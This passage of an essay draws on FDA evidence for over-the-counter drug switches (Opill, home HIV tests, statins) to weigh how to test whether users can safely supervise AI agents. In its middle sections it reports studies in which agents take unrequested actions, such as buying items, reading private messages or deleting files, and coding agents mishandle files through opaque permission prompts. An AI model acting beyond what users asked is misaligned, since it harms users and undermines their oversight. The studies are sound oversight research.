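Literacy made little difference to how well people understood the breast cancer warning, but a lot to how well they understood the condom instruction. Girls of 11 to 14 understood the breast cancer warning much better than adults did (96% against 79%) and the condom instruction much worse (66% against 86%). A gate based on age or reading level would therefore have sorted people well for some risks and badly for others.

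The scores also depended on what counted as a right answer. Many participants who got the breast cancer question wrong had correctly said that the woman shouldn't use Opill, but they cited a different line on the label, which tells people who have had any cancer to ask a doctor first. The FDA marked this wrong because many people can't easily reach a doctor who knows their history and need to understand that "do not use" is final. The company scored the same question at 88%. On the bleeding question, the company's scoring gave 93%, enough to reach the target, while the FDA's gave 86%.

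The company also chose which messages would count most. The FDA had told it to include the warning about emergency contraception, but the company left it among the secondary messages. Participants did worse on that warning than on any other message in the table. If AI companies tested their own users' understanding, they could also choose the easy questions, so an outside body would need to set the list.

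### Testing whether people can judge their own case

Some people understand a warning when it concerns a hypothetical woman but don't notice that it also applies to them. A self-selection study tests for this. Participants examine the package as they might in a shop, and the interviewer asks whether it is okay for them to use the drug and why they think so. Researchers take their medical history only afterwards, because an earlier question about cancer, for example, would direct them to the relevant line on the label. The company can also specifically recruit people who must not take the drug, without telling them why it chose them.

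The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts the participants into four groups:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Says the drug is okay for them | A (correct) | B (incorrect) |
| Does not say so | C (incorrect) | D (correct) |

It offers three ways to score the result:

- (A + D)/(A + B + C + D) is the share of all participants who decided correctly.
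- A/(A + B) is the share of those choosing the drug who are suitable for it.
- D/(B + D), the deselection rate, is the share of unsuitable people who correctly decline.

For Opill, the FDA cared most about the deselection rate. Its usual targets for the lower end of the confidence interval are 90% for that rate and 85% for correct decisions in a general population.

The overall score can hide a dangerous label when few people are unsuitable. In the general study of Opill, the FDA counted 1,680 of the 1,772 participants as suitable. If all 1,772 had said yes without reading the label, 95% would have decided correctly, but the deselection rate would have been zero. The actual participants, who had the label, scored 85% overall. A company could mislead people about an AI agent in the same way by reporting the share of all users who made the right choice about a risky setting.

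The FDA's 2013 guidance lets a company excuse wrong answers that are reasonable. Its example is a 54-year-old who wants a drug labelled for people aged 55 and over, knows the age limit, and will turn 55 within a month. The company should define such excuses before the study begins and record its decisions so that the FDA can check them.

### Women who had had breast cancer

The hormone in Opill can stimulate some breast tumours, so the company ran a separate self-selection study of 206 women with a history of breast cancer. By the FDA's count, 195 (95%) correctly declined the drug. The lower end of the confidence interval was 91%, just above the target.

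The company had counted 199 of 205 unsuitable women as declining the drug. It left out one woman because her doctor had told her she could take hormonal contraceptives and most of the company's physician panel judged her suitable. The FDA put her back among the unsuitable because it held that such a woman should be under a doctor's care, not buying the pill by herself. Four other women had said they would ask a doctor. The company counted them as declining, but the FDA did not, because the label told them not to use the drug at all.

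In a stricter analysis, the FDA also counted four women as wrong because they had declined for a mistaken reason or one unrelated to their cancer, and it excluded 12 who couldn't have children. The rate fell only to 92%, but the lower end of the interval fell to 88%, below the target, so whether the label passed could depend on a few disputed cases.

Even by the company's count, six women chose the pill. One misread the warning and thought the pill was meant for people who had had breast cancer. Another concluded that it was safe for her because she had none of the listed allergies and took none of the listed medicines. All six had normal literacy. But only ten of the 206 women had limited literacy, so the study may have overestimated how well the label would work among ordinary buyers.

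### Why the company counted 66 and the FDA counted 25

The general study, which was the opening phase of the trial in which people took Opill home, gave a much worse result. Participants, mostly at pharmacies and clinics, read the label and said whether the pill was okay for them. Those at pharmacies could then buy a month's supply for $10. The company reported that 66 of the 78 people for whom the pill was unsuitable had declined it, or 85%. The FDA reported that 25 of 92 had, or 27%.

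| Count | Unsuitable people | Correctly declined | Deselection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 78 | 66 | 85% |
| After the FDA disregarded decisions to buy | 78 | 40 | 51% |
| After the FDA reviewed individual cases | 92 | 25 | 27% |

In the first step, the FDA reclassified 354 participants who said the pill was okay for them but didn't buy it. The company had counted them as declining the pill. The FDA counted them as choosing it, because people have many reasons for not buying something, such as already using another contraceptive. Of the 354, 26 were unsuitable.

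In the second step, reviewers read the records of 45 people with cancer, liver disease or unexplained bleeding. They decided that 16 people counted as declining the pill had chosen it, and that 14 whom the company considered suitable were not. Several women first said the pill was okay for them, then refused to buy it because they wanted to talk to a doctor. The FDA accepted that as a correct decision, but it didn't accept "I don't need birth control right now".

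The company's rule is a fair guide to who would have taken Opill that week, since women who didn't buy it couldn't take it. The FDA's rule is better for judging the label, because a woman who doesn't buy Opill only because she already has a contraceptive may buy it next year, still believing it is safe for her. The same distinction applies to someone who leaves an AI agent's riskiest setting off because she doesn't need it yet.

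Some of the failures had little to do with reading. Of the 25 people who had unexplained bleeding and hadn't discussed it with a doctor, 17 failed to decline. One said that she had always had spotting and had never asked a doctor about it because it was normal for her. A clearer label might not have helped her, because she didn't think of her bleeding as unexplained. An agent's user could make a similar mistake if she knew that she should back up her files first but wrongly believed that she had.

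The study's design may have caused some of the errors. Participants had no way to leave, ask a doctor and return with an answer, even though the label told many of them to do this.

The two Opill studies are also hard to compare. The women in the breast cancer study had a definite diagnosis that the label named, while many of the people who failed in the general study had vaguer conditions and read an earlier version of the label. But the breast cancer study was more hypothetical, because nobody in it could take the pill home. In the general study, where people could, two participants with breast cancer said Opill was okay for them, although that version of the label warned against use by anyone who had ever had any cancer.

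The FDA approved the switch despite the missed targets.

### The label as a gate

The FDA counted 1,483 suitable people who chose the pill and 197 who did not, along with 67 unsuitable people who chose it and 25 who did not. If everyone would have taken the pill without the label, then the label kept 25 unsuitable people from taking it, but also 197 suitable ones. Under the decision rule, the label did more good than harm if the harm to an unsuitable user was more than 197/25, or about 7.9, times the benefit to a suitable one.

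The company's count gives almost the same ratio. The FDA's corrections imply that the company counted 526 suitable people and 66 unsuitable people who didn't select the pill, or 8.0 suitable people for each unsuitable one. The ratio barely changes because counting people who didn't buy as having declined increases both numbers. A deselection rate of 85% looks far better than 27%, but a high rate alone doesn't show that a gate is worth having.

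The two counts differ much more on whether the pill should be on sale at all. By the FDA's count, selling it without the label would do more harm than good once the harm exceeded 18.3 times the benefit, and the label would raise that limit only to 22.1. By the company's count, the label would raise the limit from 21.7 to 97, because the label failed to stop only 12 unsuitable people. A company that counted its failures leniently could therefore justify selling a much more dangerous product.

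These ratios depend on what would have happened without the label, which the study didn't test. The 197 suitable people who didn't select Opill may have had other reasons, and some might have asked a doctor and started taking it a week later. If only half of them missed the benefit because of the label, the break-even ratio would fall to 3.9. Some of the 25 unsuitable people might have declined anyway, which would raise the ratio. The calculation also treats all harm as equal, although a cancer survivor risks far more than someone with harmless spotting.

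The table of four groups works only if someone can say who is unsuitable, which is harder for AI agents than for drugs. For a drug, doctors can mostly judge this from a person's medical history, though the FDA and the company still disagreed about 14 people. Users of agents have no comparable history. The risk also depends on what the user has connected to the agent, so a study would have to classify each combination of person and task.

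### Do people understand permission prompts?

Yan's (2026) experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is the closest thing to a self-selection study of permission prompts. Yan also reviews earlier research on phones and computers, which found that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions and that repeated requests may wear them down.

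Yan recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The agent took the other seven on its own initiative, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The prompts described every action in plain language.

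One group approved or rejected each action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | AI model screened first | Wrote own rules |
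|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

In the first group, people approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions. In the FDA's terms, they correctly rejected 60%, far short of 90%. Most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless, but 12 of 34 let it read private messages and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They also completed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing at random.

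Screening by the AI model didn't help much. The model identified every unrequested action, but people still made the final decision, and they approved 46% of those actions. Other designs in which software detects the danger and a person decides what to do may have the same weakness.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's data can't show that. All three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between their ratings. A company that asked these users how much in control they felt would have learned little about how well its permission system protected them.

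Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, so the comparison between groups is weaker than a fully randomized one. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writing group and the people who decided every action remained statistically reliable. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the exercise and had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home.

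The participants may also have been more careful because they had all just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an agent to take. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) went further, asking people about their privacy concerns first and attaching a warning to every permission question. That design may suit research on people's preferences, but it would be wrong for testing whether they notice danger unprompted. Drug companies ask about medical history last to avoid this kind of prompting.

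Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake, either. Yan defined such actions by the task, but a traveller may be glad of a lounge pass she never thought to ask for. In the two groups that didn't write rules, the outcome matched what people had earlier said they wanted about three-quarters of the time. The mismatches in the remaining quarter may be a better sign of poor judgement than the approvals, although people can also change their minds for good reasons.

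### When the prompt is the problem

Yan's participants knew what each action was, but many users of coding agents see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that how users reviewed the agent's actions had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what would happen. In one, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

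The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often people prevent one by reading a prompt. But it does show what a comprehension study could test, which is whether people who are shown a prompt can say which files the command would change. If even skilled programmers couldn't, the company would have to rewrite the prompt, and a gate that admitted only skilled programmers would achieve little.

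Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee protection either. Yan also built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. When users forbade a category in simulation, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in it, so a user could understand the rule "never delete anything", set it correctly and still lose a file.

Experience doesn't make people supervise agents consistently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) drew on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey. It found that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on time and fatigue. This limits what an entrance test can measure, because someone who reads every prompt carefully during an exam may approve prompts without reading them when tired.

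The practitioners also wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An ordinary prompt to allow or deny a command gives them none of this information.

### Do people know how good they are with AI?

Instead of testing users, a company could ask them whether they feel ready to use an agent, but this would work only if people judged their own readiness accurately.

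In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the US 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of people working without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

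Doing the problems didn't correct participants' expectations. They had predicted a score of 16.0 beforehand, and their estimate afterwards was a little higher. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, which would give someone supervising an agent little sign of where to look for errors. Strong performers also overestimated themselves, but by less than weak ones.

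Participants with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Fernandes and colleagues measured that knowledge with a questionnaire, in which some people may have overrated themselves just as they overrated their scores. The result therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Scores for critical appraisal and practical use of AI had no reliable link with overestimation, so the study doesn't support using AI literacy as a stand-in for self-knowledge.

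A second experiment, in which 452 people could earn money by judging their performance accurately, found the same pattern. Both experiments used an old model. AI has improved so much since 2024 that people who expect it to solve nearly all such problems would now be closer to the truth. Misplaced confidence is now probably a greater risk on harder tasks, including the long ones that people hand to agents.

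People also misjudge how much they will rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. On the easy versions, which included sums such as 27 + 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. If people can't predict whether they will use AI for a simple sum, their promise to check an agent's work carefully is a weak condition of access.

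Training may help even when people's opinions of their own skills don't change. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied an AI literacy workshop for students who then used a chatbot in a science task. The workshop had clearer effects on their behaviour during the task than on their ratings of their own skills, and those ratings predicted neither their behaviour nor their final performance. A confidence questionnaire would have missed most of what the workshop achieved. A company would have to watch someone supervise an agent to find out whether they are ready to do it.

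## Actual-use trials

Actual-use trials are a standard way for drug companies to observe people using a product unsupervised. Participants choose a drug based on its packaging, usually pay for it, take it home and use it with only the label to guide them. The FDA may want such a trial when a drug works only if people take it on schedule, when they might take too much, or when they must recognise for themselves that they should stop. Label and self-selection studies can't show how people will behave in these cases, because understanding an instruction to take a pill at the same time every day is much easier than following it for six months.

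### The usual design

Most actual-use trials have a single arm and are open-label, so everyone gets the drug and knows what it is. Researchers run them at many sites, often pharmacies, and try to recruit anyone who might want to buy the product. They record whether people follow the dosing directions, what side effects they have, whether they stop or see a doctor when the label tells them to, and sometimes whether the drug still works.

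These trials only partly resemble ordinary use. An ordinary shopper doesn't sign a consent form, take a pregnancy test or go through her medical history before paying. At home, keeping a diary or expecting a nurse's call may remind a participant to take pills she would otherwise forget. *Interest in Continued Use After Participation in a Study*, a survey of people who had taken part in the Opill trial, notes that they may also have been more motivated than the general public. These differences probably make the results look better than they would in ordinary use.

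*Twenty-Five Years of FDA Prescription-to-Nonprescription Switch Approvals (2001–2025)* (Iamukova, 2026) reports that drug companies often run these trials before a switch. One is under way for the erectile dysfunction drug tadalafil. RAPS's *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity* reports that an industry association called the FDA's demands for consumer studies unclear and overly burdensome. A November 2025 law requires the FDA to write new guidance.

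### Six months with Opill

The Opill trial, called ACCESS, ran from September 2019 to August 2021 at 36 sites: 25 pharmacies, ten clinics for women or adolescents, and one site that enrolled people remotely. Each pack held 28 tablets, and people could buy three at once for $20. Of the 955 people who obtained the pill, 883 reported using it, for up to 24 weeks.

Participants recorded their use in an electronic diary, usually on their own phones. The form for each day appeared the next day, and they had up to ten days to fill it in. They reported whether they had taken a tablet, at what time, and whether they had taken another. Everyone got a reminder every four days. Nurses also phoned seven times with scripted questions about side effects, other medicines and how participants were taking the pill. The company calculated its adherence results from the diary, not from these calls.

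Problems with diary software had already ended one of the company's trials, OPTION. It was supposed to last 16 weeks, but the company stopped it about three months after the first participant's visit. Staff couldn't find some participants' records in the system or interview people whose names they couldn't search for, and some staff could see participants' identifying details. Although 109 people had recorded taking the pill, the company analysed none of the planned results. It chose a different software supplier for ACCESS.

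The table shows the FDA's comparison of the ACCESS results under different assumptions. "Over-reporters" are the participants who claimed to have taken more tablets than the study had given them. As in the label studies, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to reach the target.

| Measure | Target | Company's result | Over-reporters left out | Over-reporters counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
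| Days on which users took the pill | 85% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Same, with blank diary days counted as missed pills | 85% | 86% | 85% | 58% |
| Users who took it on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Same, with blank diary days counted as missed pills | 85% | 72% | 70% | 49% |
| Doses taken at the right time of day | 80% | 96% | 95% | 64% |
| Same, with blank diary days counted as missed pills | 80% | 89% | 88% | 59% |

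The company's most impressive figures are averages over days, which can hide a minority of people who often forget the pill. The FDA thought a more meaningful measure was the share of users who took it on at least 85% of days. By the company's count, 85% of users did so, but the lower end of the interval was 82%, so the trial missed that target even before anyone corrected for over-reporting.

The 96% for timing also overstates adherence, because the company left out days on which people took no pill. A woman who took her pill at 8 a.m. every day except Sunday would have scored 100%. When the FDA counted skipped days as failures, the figure fell to 89%. Only 74% of users took the pill on time on at least 85% of days.

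All these measures cover only the period between a user's first and last reported tablets. Someone who took the pill perfectly for two weeks and then quit would have counted as fully adherent. This matters because 413 of the 883 users left the trial early. The researchers lost contact with 225 of them, and 188 withdrew, including 45 who had side effects or other medical problems.

### More tablets than the study had supplied

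The FDA's reviewers compared the diaries with the supply records and found that 261 users, or 30%, had reported taking more tablets than they had received. The company called this "improbable dosing". Most of these users had bought only one or three packs. Someone who bought one pack of 28 tablets and reported taking one every day for 24 weeks would have recorded 168 tablets.

The diary made this easy. It did not check entries against a participant's supply, and it kept accepting them after her final interview. Someone who returned after a gap had to go through every blank day in order. The study also paid participants for each diary day they completed, whether or not they reported taking a tablet. The company suspected that the worst over-reporters were staying in the study for the money without buying more packs, but the FDA considered this speculative.

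The company later interviewed 76 of the 261. Almost half said they had over-reported by accident. Another 23 said they had extra birth control, mostly additional packs from the study site. The FDA gave these answers little weight, partly because the interviews took place one to three years after people enrolled.

Leaving out the 261 could remove the people who had most trouble with the directions, because limited literacy was more common among them than among everyone else (20% against 11%). Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, since many may have taken the pill properly but filled in the diary badly. If none of them took it on at least 85% of days, the rate for all users was 59%, as in the table. If all of them did, it was about 88%. The target lies between these two figures, and the trial can't show which is closer to the true rate.

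Even that range assumes that the other 622 users reported accurately. The supply records could reveal over-reporting only when people claimed more tablets than they had received, so anyone with spare packs at home could exaggerate unnoticed. According to *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), which sets out the FDA's reasons for its decision on Opill, 39% of these users reported more than one tablet on at least one day. Some may have taken a late tablet and the next one on the same day, but a few reported as many as five, and Murry thought over-reporting was pervasive.

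A trial of AI agents could avoid part of this problem because software can log each action an agent takes and each permission prompt its user approves. The log wouldn't show whether the user read the prompt.

The Opill trial also recorded whether people acted on warnings, but the warnings applied to few of them. Eleven users combined Opill with another hormonal contraceptive, which the label told them not to do, and only three reported stopping the other product. Twenty participants were taking a medicine that might make Opill less effective, and the label told them to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. Two declined Opill because of this warning. Three more talked to a professional about the pill, but nobody recorded whether they did so before starting it.

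For some warnings, the company gave participants credit for any conversation with a health professional, whatever its subject or timing, while the FDA gave no credit if the conversation was about something else. A study of whether an agent's users ask for help would also have to decide which conversations to count, since asking a colleague after the agent has deleted a database offers little protection.

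### Why the advisers voted yes

In May 2023 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 0 in favour of the switch. The FDA had asked them whether there was enough information to conclude that people would probably use the pill properly, "such that the benefits" of selling it without a prescription exceeded the risks (Horn, 2023, *FDA Charge to the Committee*). An adviser could therefore doubt the diaries and still vote yes if the pill seemed safe and useful enough. HBW Insight, a trade publication, quotes one who still had questions about the improbable dosing but thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

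The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) show that the advisers relied heavily on clinical experience. They thought most people would take the pill correctly and serious harm would be rare. They also argued that adolescents and people with limited literacy had the most to gain, because these groups have a high risk of unintended pregnancy and their main obstacle is getting contraception at all. One adviser worried that adolescents and older users might not understand the instructions. The unanimous vote is good evidence that experts thought the pill should be on sale, but it adds little to what the trial showed about adherence.

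The FDA also asked how the company should change the design if it had to run another trial. The advisers stressed that they didn't want to delay the pill, then suggested not tying participants' pay to the number of diary entries and having participants explain the diary instructions back to the staff. Some wanted a pilot test of the diary. They also proposed daily reminders to record each tablet as people took it. The reminders would improve the records but make the trial less natural, because they would also remind people to take the tablets.

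### How the FDA decided

The FDA approved Opill on July 13, 2023, making it the first daily contraceptive pill available in the US without a prescription. Murry, then deputy director of the agency's Office of Nonprescription Drugs, wrote that the hardest part had been deciding whether to approve it despite the improbable dosing. She conceded that the trial had produced no reliable data on daily use, and instead argued for approval based on what women would otherwise be using.

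She compared methods by the expected number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year. For methods already sold without a prescription, such as condoms and spermicides, the figure is 14 to 28. The estimate for Opill from the trial was 4.4, excluding the over-reporters, though the confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 8.8. Murry expected about 7, or somewhat more, in ordinary use.

FDA analysts also looked at what contraception participants had been using when they joined. About 35% had been using none, and the analysts expected 85% of women using none to become pregnant within a year. Averaged over all participants' previous methods, the expected pregnancy rate was 38% to 41%. Murry thought it extremely likely that Opill would do better than that, even if people used it imperfectly.

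The women who had used no contraception account for about 30 of those 38 to 41 percentage points. Some of them may not have needed it, and the researchers didn't ask participants under 18 about their sexual history. But even if half of these women had no risk of pregnancy, the average would still be 23% to 26%, far above 7%. The argument is weaker for women who might give up a more reliable prescription method, such as an intrauterine device. Murry accepted that these women could have slightly more unintended pregnancies.

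She also expected a few women with hormone-sensitive cancers to take the pill by mistake, and judged that preventing many unintended pregnancies would outweigh this harm. The company agreed to add two messages to the packaging about points that many people had misunderstood in the label study. The message on the blister pack concerned back-up contraception after a missed tablet, and the one on the front of the box said that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. Murry wrote that the FDA would expect future applicants to show, before starting the main trial, that people can fill in a diary correctly.

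For AI agents, this reasoning would mean comparing an agent's mistakes with those its users make by hand or with a less autonomous tool. An agent that gets some expense claims wrong may still be an improvement for someone who gets many of them wrong. But the FDA tolerated poor data because the pill had a long safety record and the alternatives were much worse. A company asking to release a riskier agent to people who already have a good alternative would have a weaker case.

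### A home test with a right answer

In 2012, the FDA accepted a measurable loss of accuracy when it approved the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a vial of solution and reads the result after 20 to 40 minutes. Trained technicians had been able to use a version of the test since 2004 (FDA, 2012). Researchers can check each result against a laboratory blood test, unlike a diary entry about taking a pill.

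*First rapid over-the-counter home HIV test given OK* describes a trial of 5,662 people. Researchers took blood at the first visit and offered the kit at the second, when people could turn it down, as they could in a shop. POZ, a magazine about HIV, reported that the home test detected about 93% of infections, compared with 99% for the professional version. The FDA later put the home figure at about 92%, so the test misses about one infected person in 12. False positives were rarer at home, with about one for every 3,750 correct negative results, compared with one for every 462 in professional use.

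The estimate of missed infections was less precise than the trial's size suggests, because it relied only on infected participants. *Rationale and design of FORTH*, the plan for an Australian study of home testing, gives the share of infections detected as 91.7%, with a confidence interval from 84.2% to 96.3%. The FDA's advisers had traditionally wanted the lower end to reach 95%.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because some participants may have tested too soon after infection for the kit to detect it, as POZ noted. *Accuracy and User-Acceptability of HIV Self-Testing* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2012) reports a fairer comparison, in which 994 people in Singapore tested themselves using picture instructions before a health worker tested them again. The self-tests detected 97.4% of infections, according to *Exploring the diagnostic accuracy of an HIV self-test*. But health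 workers interpreted both sets of results, so the comparison measures only how well people performed the test, not how well they read it.

Reading the result may be the harder part of self-testing. *Exploring the diagnostic accuracy of an HIV self-test* also describes a study by Peck and colleagues in which fewer than a quarter of unsupervised participants performed a self-test correctly. People who got a faint positive line interpreted it correctly only 27% of the time.

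How researchers count uncertain answers can change the result a great deal, as it did for Opill. In a South African study, *Feasibility and robustness of an oral HIV self-test in a rural community*, participants correctly read 101 of 102 positive results, or 99%. The calculation left out 11 other people with HIV because they were unsure of their result, thought the test was invalid or gave no clear answer. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 89%. Still, people who are unsure have a reason to test again, so they are safer than those who wrongly believe they are uninfected.

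The FDA accepted the lower accuracy because the test could reach people who weren't being tested. About 1.2 million Americans had HIV, and roughly one in five of them didn't know. According to POZ, the FDA's analysis suggested that the home test might identify 45,000 infected people, while trial data implied about 3,800 false negatives a year. That is about 12 infections found for each one missed. Under the decision rule, the test is worth selling unless a false negative does more than about 12 times as much harm as detecting an infection does good. At the lowest accuracy consistent with the trial, the limit would be about six times. The advisers again voted 17 to 0 in favour.

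This calculation assumes that the buyers wouldn't otherwise have been tested. An infected person who skips a clinic appointment because the kit is more convenient lowers their chance of detection from 99% to 92%. The home test still finds more infections overall unless more than about 93% of infected buyers would otherwise have gone to a clinic. The true break-even point is lower, because false reassurance can lead someone to delay treatment or infect others.

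The FDA also kept professionals involved after the test. The instructions tell people with a positive result to confirm it in a medical setting, and the manufacturer runs a 24-hour helpline. People with a false negative have less reason to follow up, though the FDA's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test* advises anyone with a recent risk of infection to test again later. The test is still on sale, and people as young as 14 may now use it.

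### Rare harms, slow changes and the missing comparison

The Opill trial had 883 users, far too few to measure rare harms. Four people had serious medical problems other than pregnancy, and one user had a blood clot. Murry couldn't draw a conclusion from that one clot.

The trial also excluded the people Opill was most likely to hurt. Two participants, one with breast cancer and the other with metastatic melanoma, tried to buy the pill, and the researchers had to turn them away. This was the only responsible choice, but it meant that nobody could observe the harm that follows when such a person ignores the label. Researchers testing an AI agent would probably block its most destructive actions for the same reason, so their accident figures would be too low for the agent people eventually use.

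A 24-week trial also can't show what happens after several years, when the nurses have stopped calling and the novelty has worn off. About half of the users were still reporting their tablet use in the last four weeks, and they were probably more diligent than those who had left. Opill has at least kept the active ingredient and dose that the FDA approved in 1973, whereas an AI company may replace the model behind an agent within months of a trial.

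Finally, nobody in the trial got Opill from a doctor. People forget prescribed pills too, so the missed adherence target may mostly reflect ordinary forgetfulness rather than the lack of supervision. The original prescription studies found 2.3 pregnancies per 100 women in a year, against 4.4 in ACCESS, but the comparison is unreliable. The FDA points out that the older studies followed some participants for up to five years and included women as old as 49, an age when fertility is lower. To find out how much a professional adds, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to get the product through one.

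## Screening software in place of a professional

Buyers guided by a label have to work out for themselves whether a drug suits them. Software could do that part of a doctor's job. Attempts to sell statins without a prescription in the US allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart attacks. The drug company Merck tried to sell one with a label as the buyer's main guide, and researchers later tested another with a web application that checked each person's eligibility.

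### Mevacor and its label

Merck brought Mevacor, its brand of lovastatin, to the FDA's outside advisers three times between 2000 and 2007. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* describes the last plan for selling it over the counter. Buyers would take 20 mg a day to help prevent a first heart attack. Men had to be at least 45 and women at least 55, with LDL cholesterol between 130 and 170 mg/dL and one other risk factor for heart disease. High cholesterol causes no symptoms, so buyers would need a blood test result and would have to consider it together with their age and medical history.

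In Merck's CUSTOM trial, people examined over-the-counter lovastatin in realistic storefronts and could use it for 26 weeks. Melin, Struble and colleagues (2004) reported in *A Consumer Use Study of Over-the-Counter Lovastatin (CUSTOM)* that 3,316 people considered the drug and 1,061 took at least one tablet. The researchers judged that 84% of those who considered it had made an appropriate initial decision.

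An FDA reviewer concluded from the same trial that most consumers couldn't choose correctly without a health professional. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor at the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted the review to the advisers in 2005 in *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)*. He opposed the switch, so he had reason to pick the worst figures. He cited 484 users who had initially chosen correctly, only 68 of them without a doctor's input.

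Much of the disagreement probably comes from the 2,255 people who considered Mevacor and didn't take it. If they and the reviewer's 484 users all decided correctly, the success rate was 83%, close to the published figure. But if both documents counted users the same way, only 46% of the people who took the drug chose correctly, and 6% did so unaided.

Melin and colleagues saw the frequent contact with doctors as a success because the materials had encouraged it. But the advisers voted 20 to 3 against the switch in January 2005. According to The Hospitalist, most of them did not expect buyers to consult professionals as often once the drug was on sale.

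A label comprehension study had shown a similar weakness. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, report that more than 90% of participants understood basic facts such as the dose, and about 90% understood individual warnings, for example about pregnancy or liver disease. Yet of 209 people who thought they could start the drug right away, only three met every condition on the label. Catlin and Brass attribute that figure to an actual-use study, but the FDA summary that Wolfe quotes attributes it to the label study.

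A buyer who must apply six conditions, with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, will get all six right only 53% of the time. Three out of 209 is far worse, so misreading can't be the whole explanation. Some people may have understood the cholesterol limits but not known their own cholesterol level, or decided that they were close enough. Such near misses may sometimes have been harmless, since a healthy woman of 54 would have counted as an error.

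### The third attempt

Merck then rewrote the label, added a decision tree and ran a new self-selection study called SELECT. More than 1,400 people took part in a simulated shop, with a pharmacist available to answer questions. About 72% judged their own suitability correctly. In one group of 662 people, 439 correctly decided that the drug wasn't for them and 34 correctly decided that it was.

The 72% is less impressive than it looks. In *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, Wolfe cites an FDA reviewer's finding that 75% of people who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it. The figure ranged from 65% to 93%, depending on sex and the part of the study. Whenever more than half of the would-be buyers are unsuitable, turning everyone away would produce more correct decisions than the label did.

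Some of these mistakes could have been harmful. About 30% of participants with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke wanted to buy Mevacor, although it was meant for people at lower risk. In this group, half of those already taking a cholesterol drug said they would switch to Mevacor, which would have been a weaker treatment for most of them. Almost a third of all would-be buyers already on such a drug planned to take both, which can increase the risk of muscle damage. Another 21.5% of would-be buyers had such a low risk of heart disease that no evidence showed the drug would help them.

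In December 2007 the advisers voted 11 to 2 that SELECT hadn't shown that consumers could choose appropriately, and 10 to 2 against approval, with one abstention. They generally agreed that the drug itself was safe and effective. Thomas Pickering, a Columbia University doctor who voted for the switch, called statins "incredibly safe" and said that many people who needed one weren't taking it.

The decision rule helps explain how advisers could disagree over the same data. With three unsuitable buyers for every suitable one, selling the drug does more good than harm only if the benefit to a suitable buyer is more than three times the average harm to an unsuitable one. Someone who thinks statins are nearly harmless could conclude that this condition is met, but the heart patients who planned to give up a stronger drug are a good reason to doubt it.

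Merck had already received two rejection letters from the FDA before the 2007 vote, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007), and it never won approval. Britain kept a professional involved. From 2004, it let pharmacists sell simvastatin, another statin, without a prescription. Wolfe cites a survey in which pharmacists stressed the need for a full assessment of the customer's heart risk and access to complete clinical information, which suggests that even trained people wanted more information than a conversation at the counter could provide.

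### The TACTiC trial

Researchers led by the cardiologist Steven Nissen had software combine the criteria. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* summarises their 2024 trial of 1,196 people with a median age of 63. Participants typed their personal details, cholesterol results, blood pressure and other medicines into a web application, which applied treatment guidelines and answered "do not use", "ask a doctor" or "OK to use". People who got either of the last two answers could continue. They reviewed their results with a clinician online and then started six months of rosuvastatin at a low dose of 5 mg a day.

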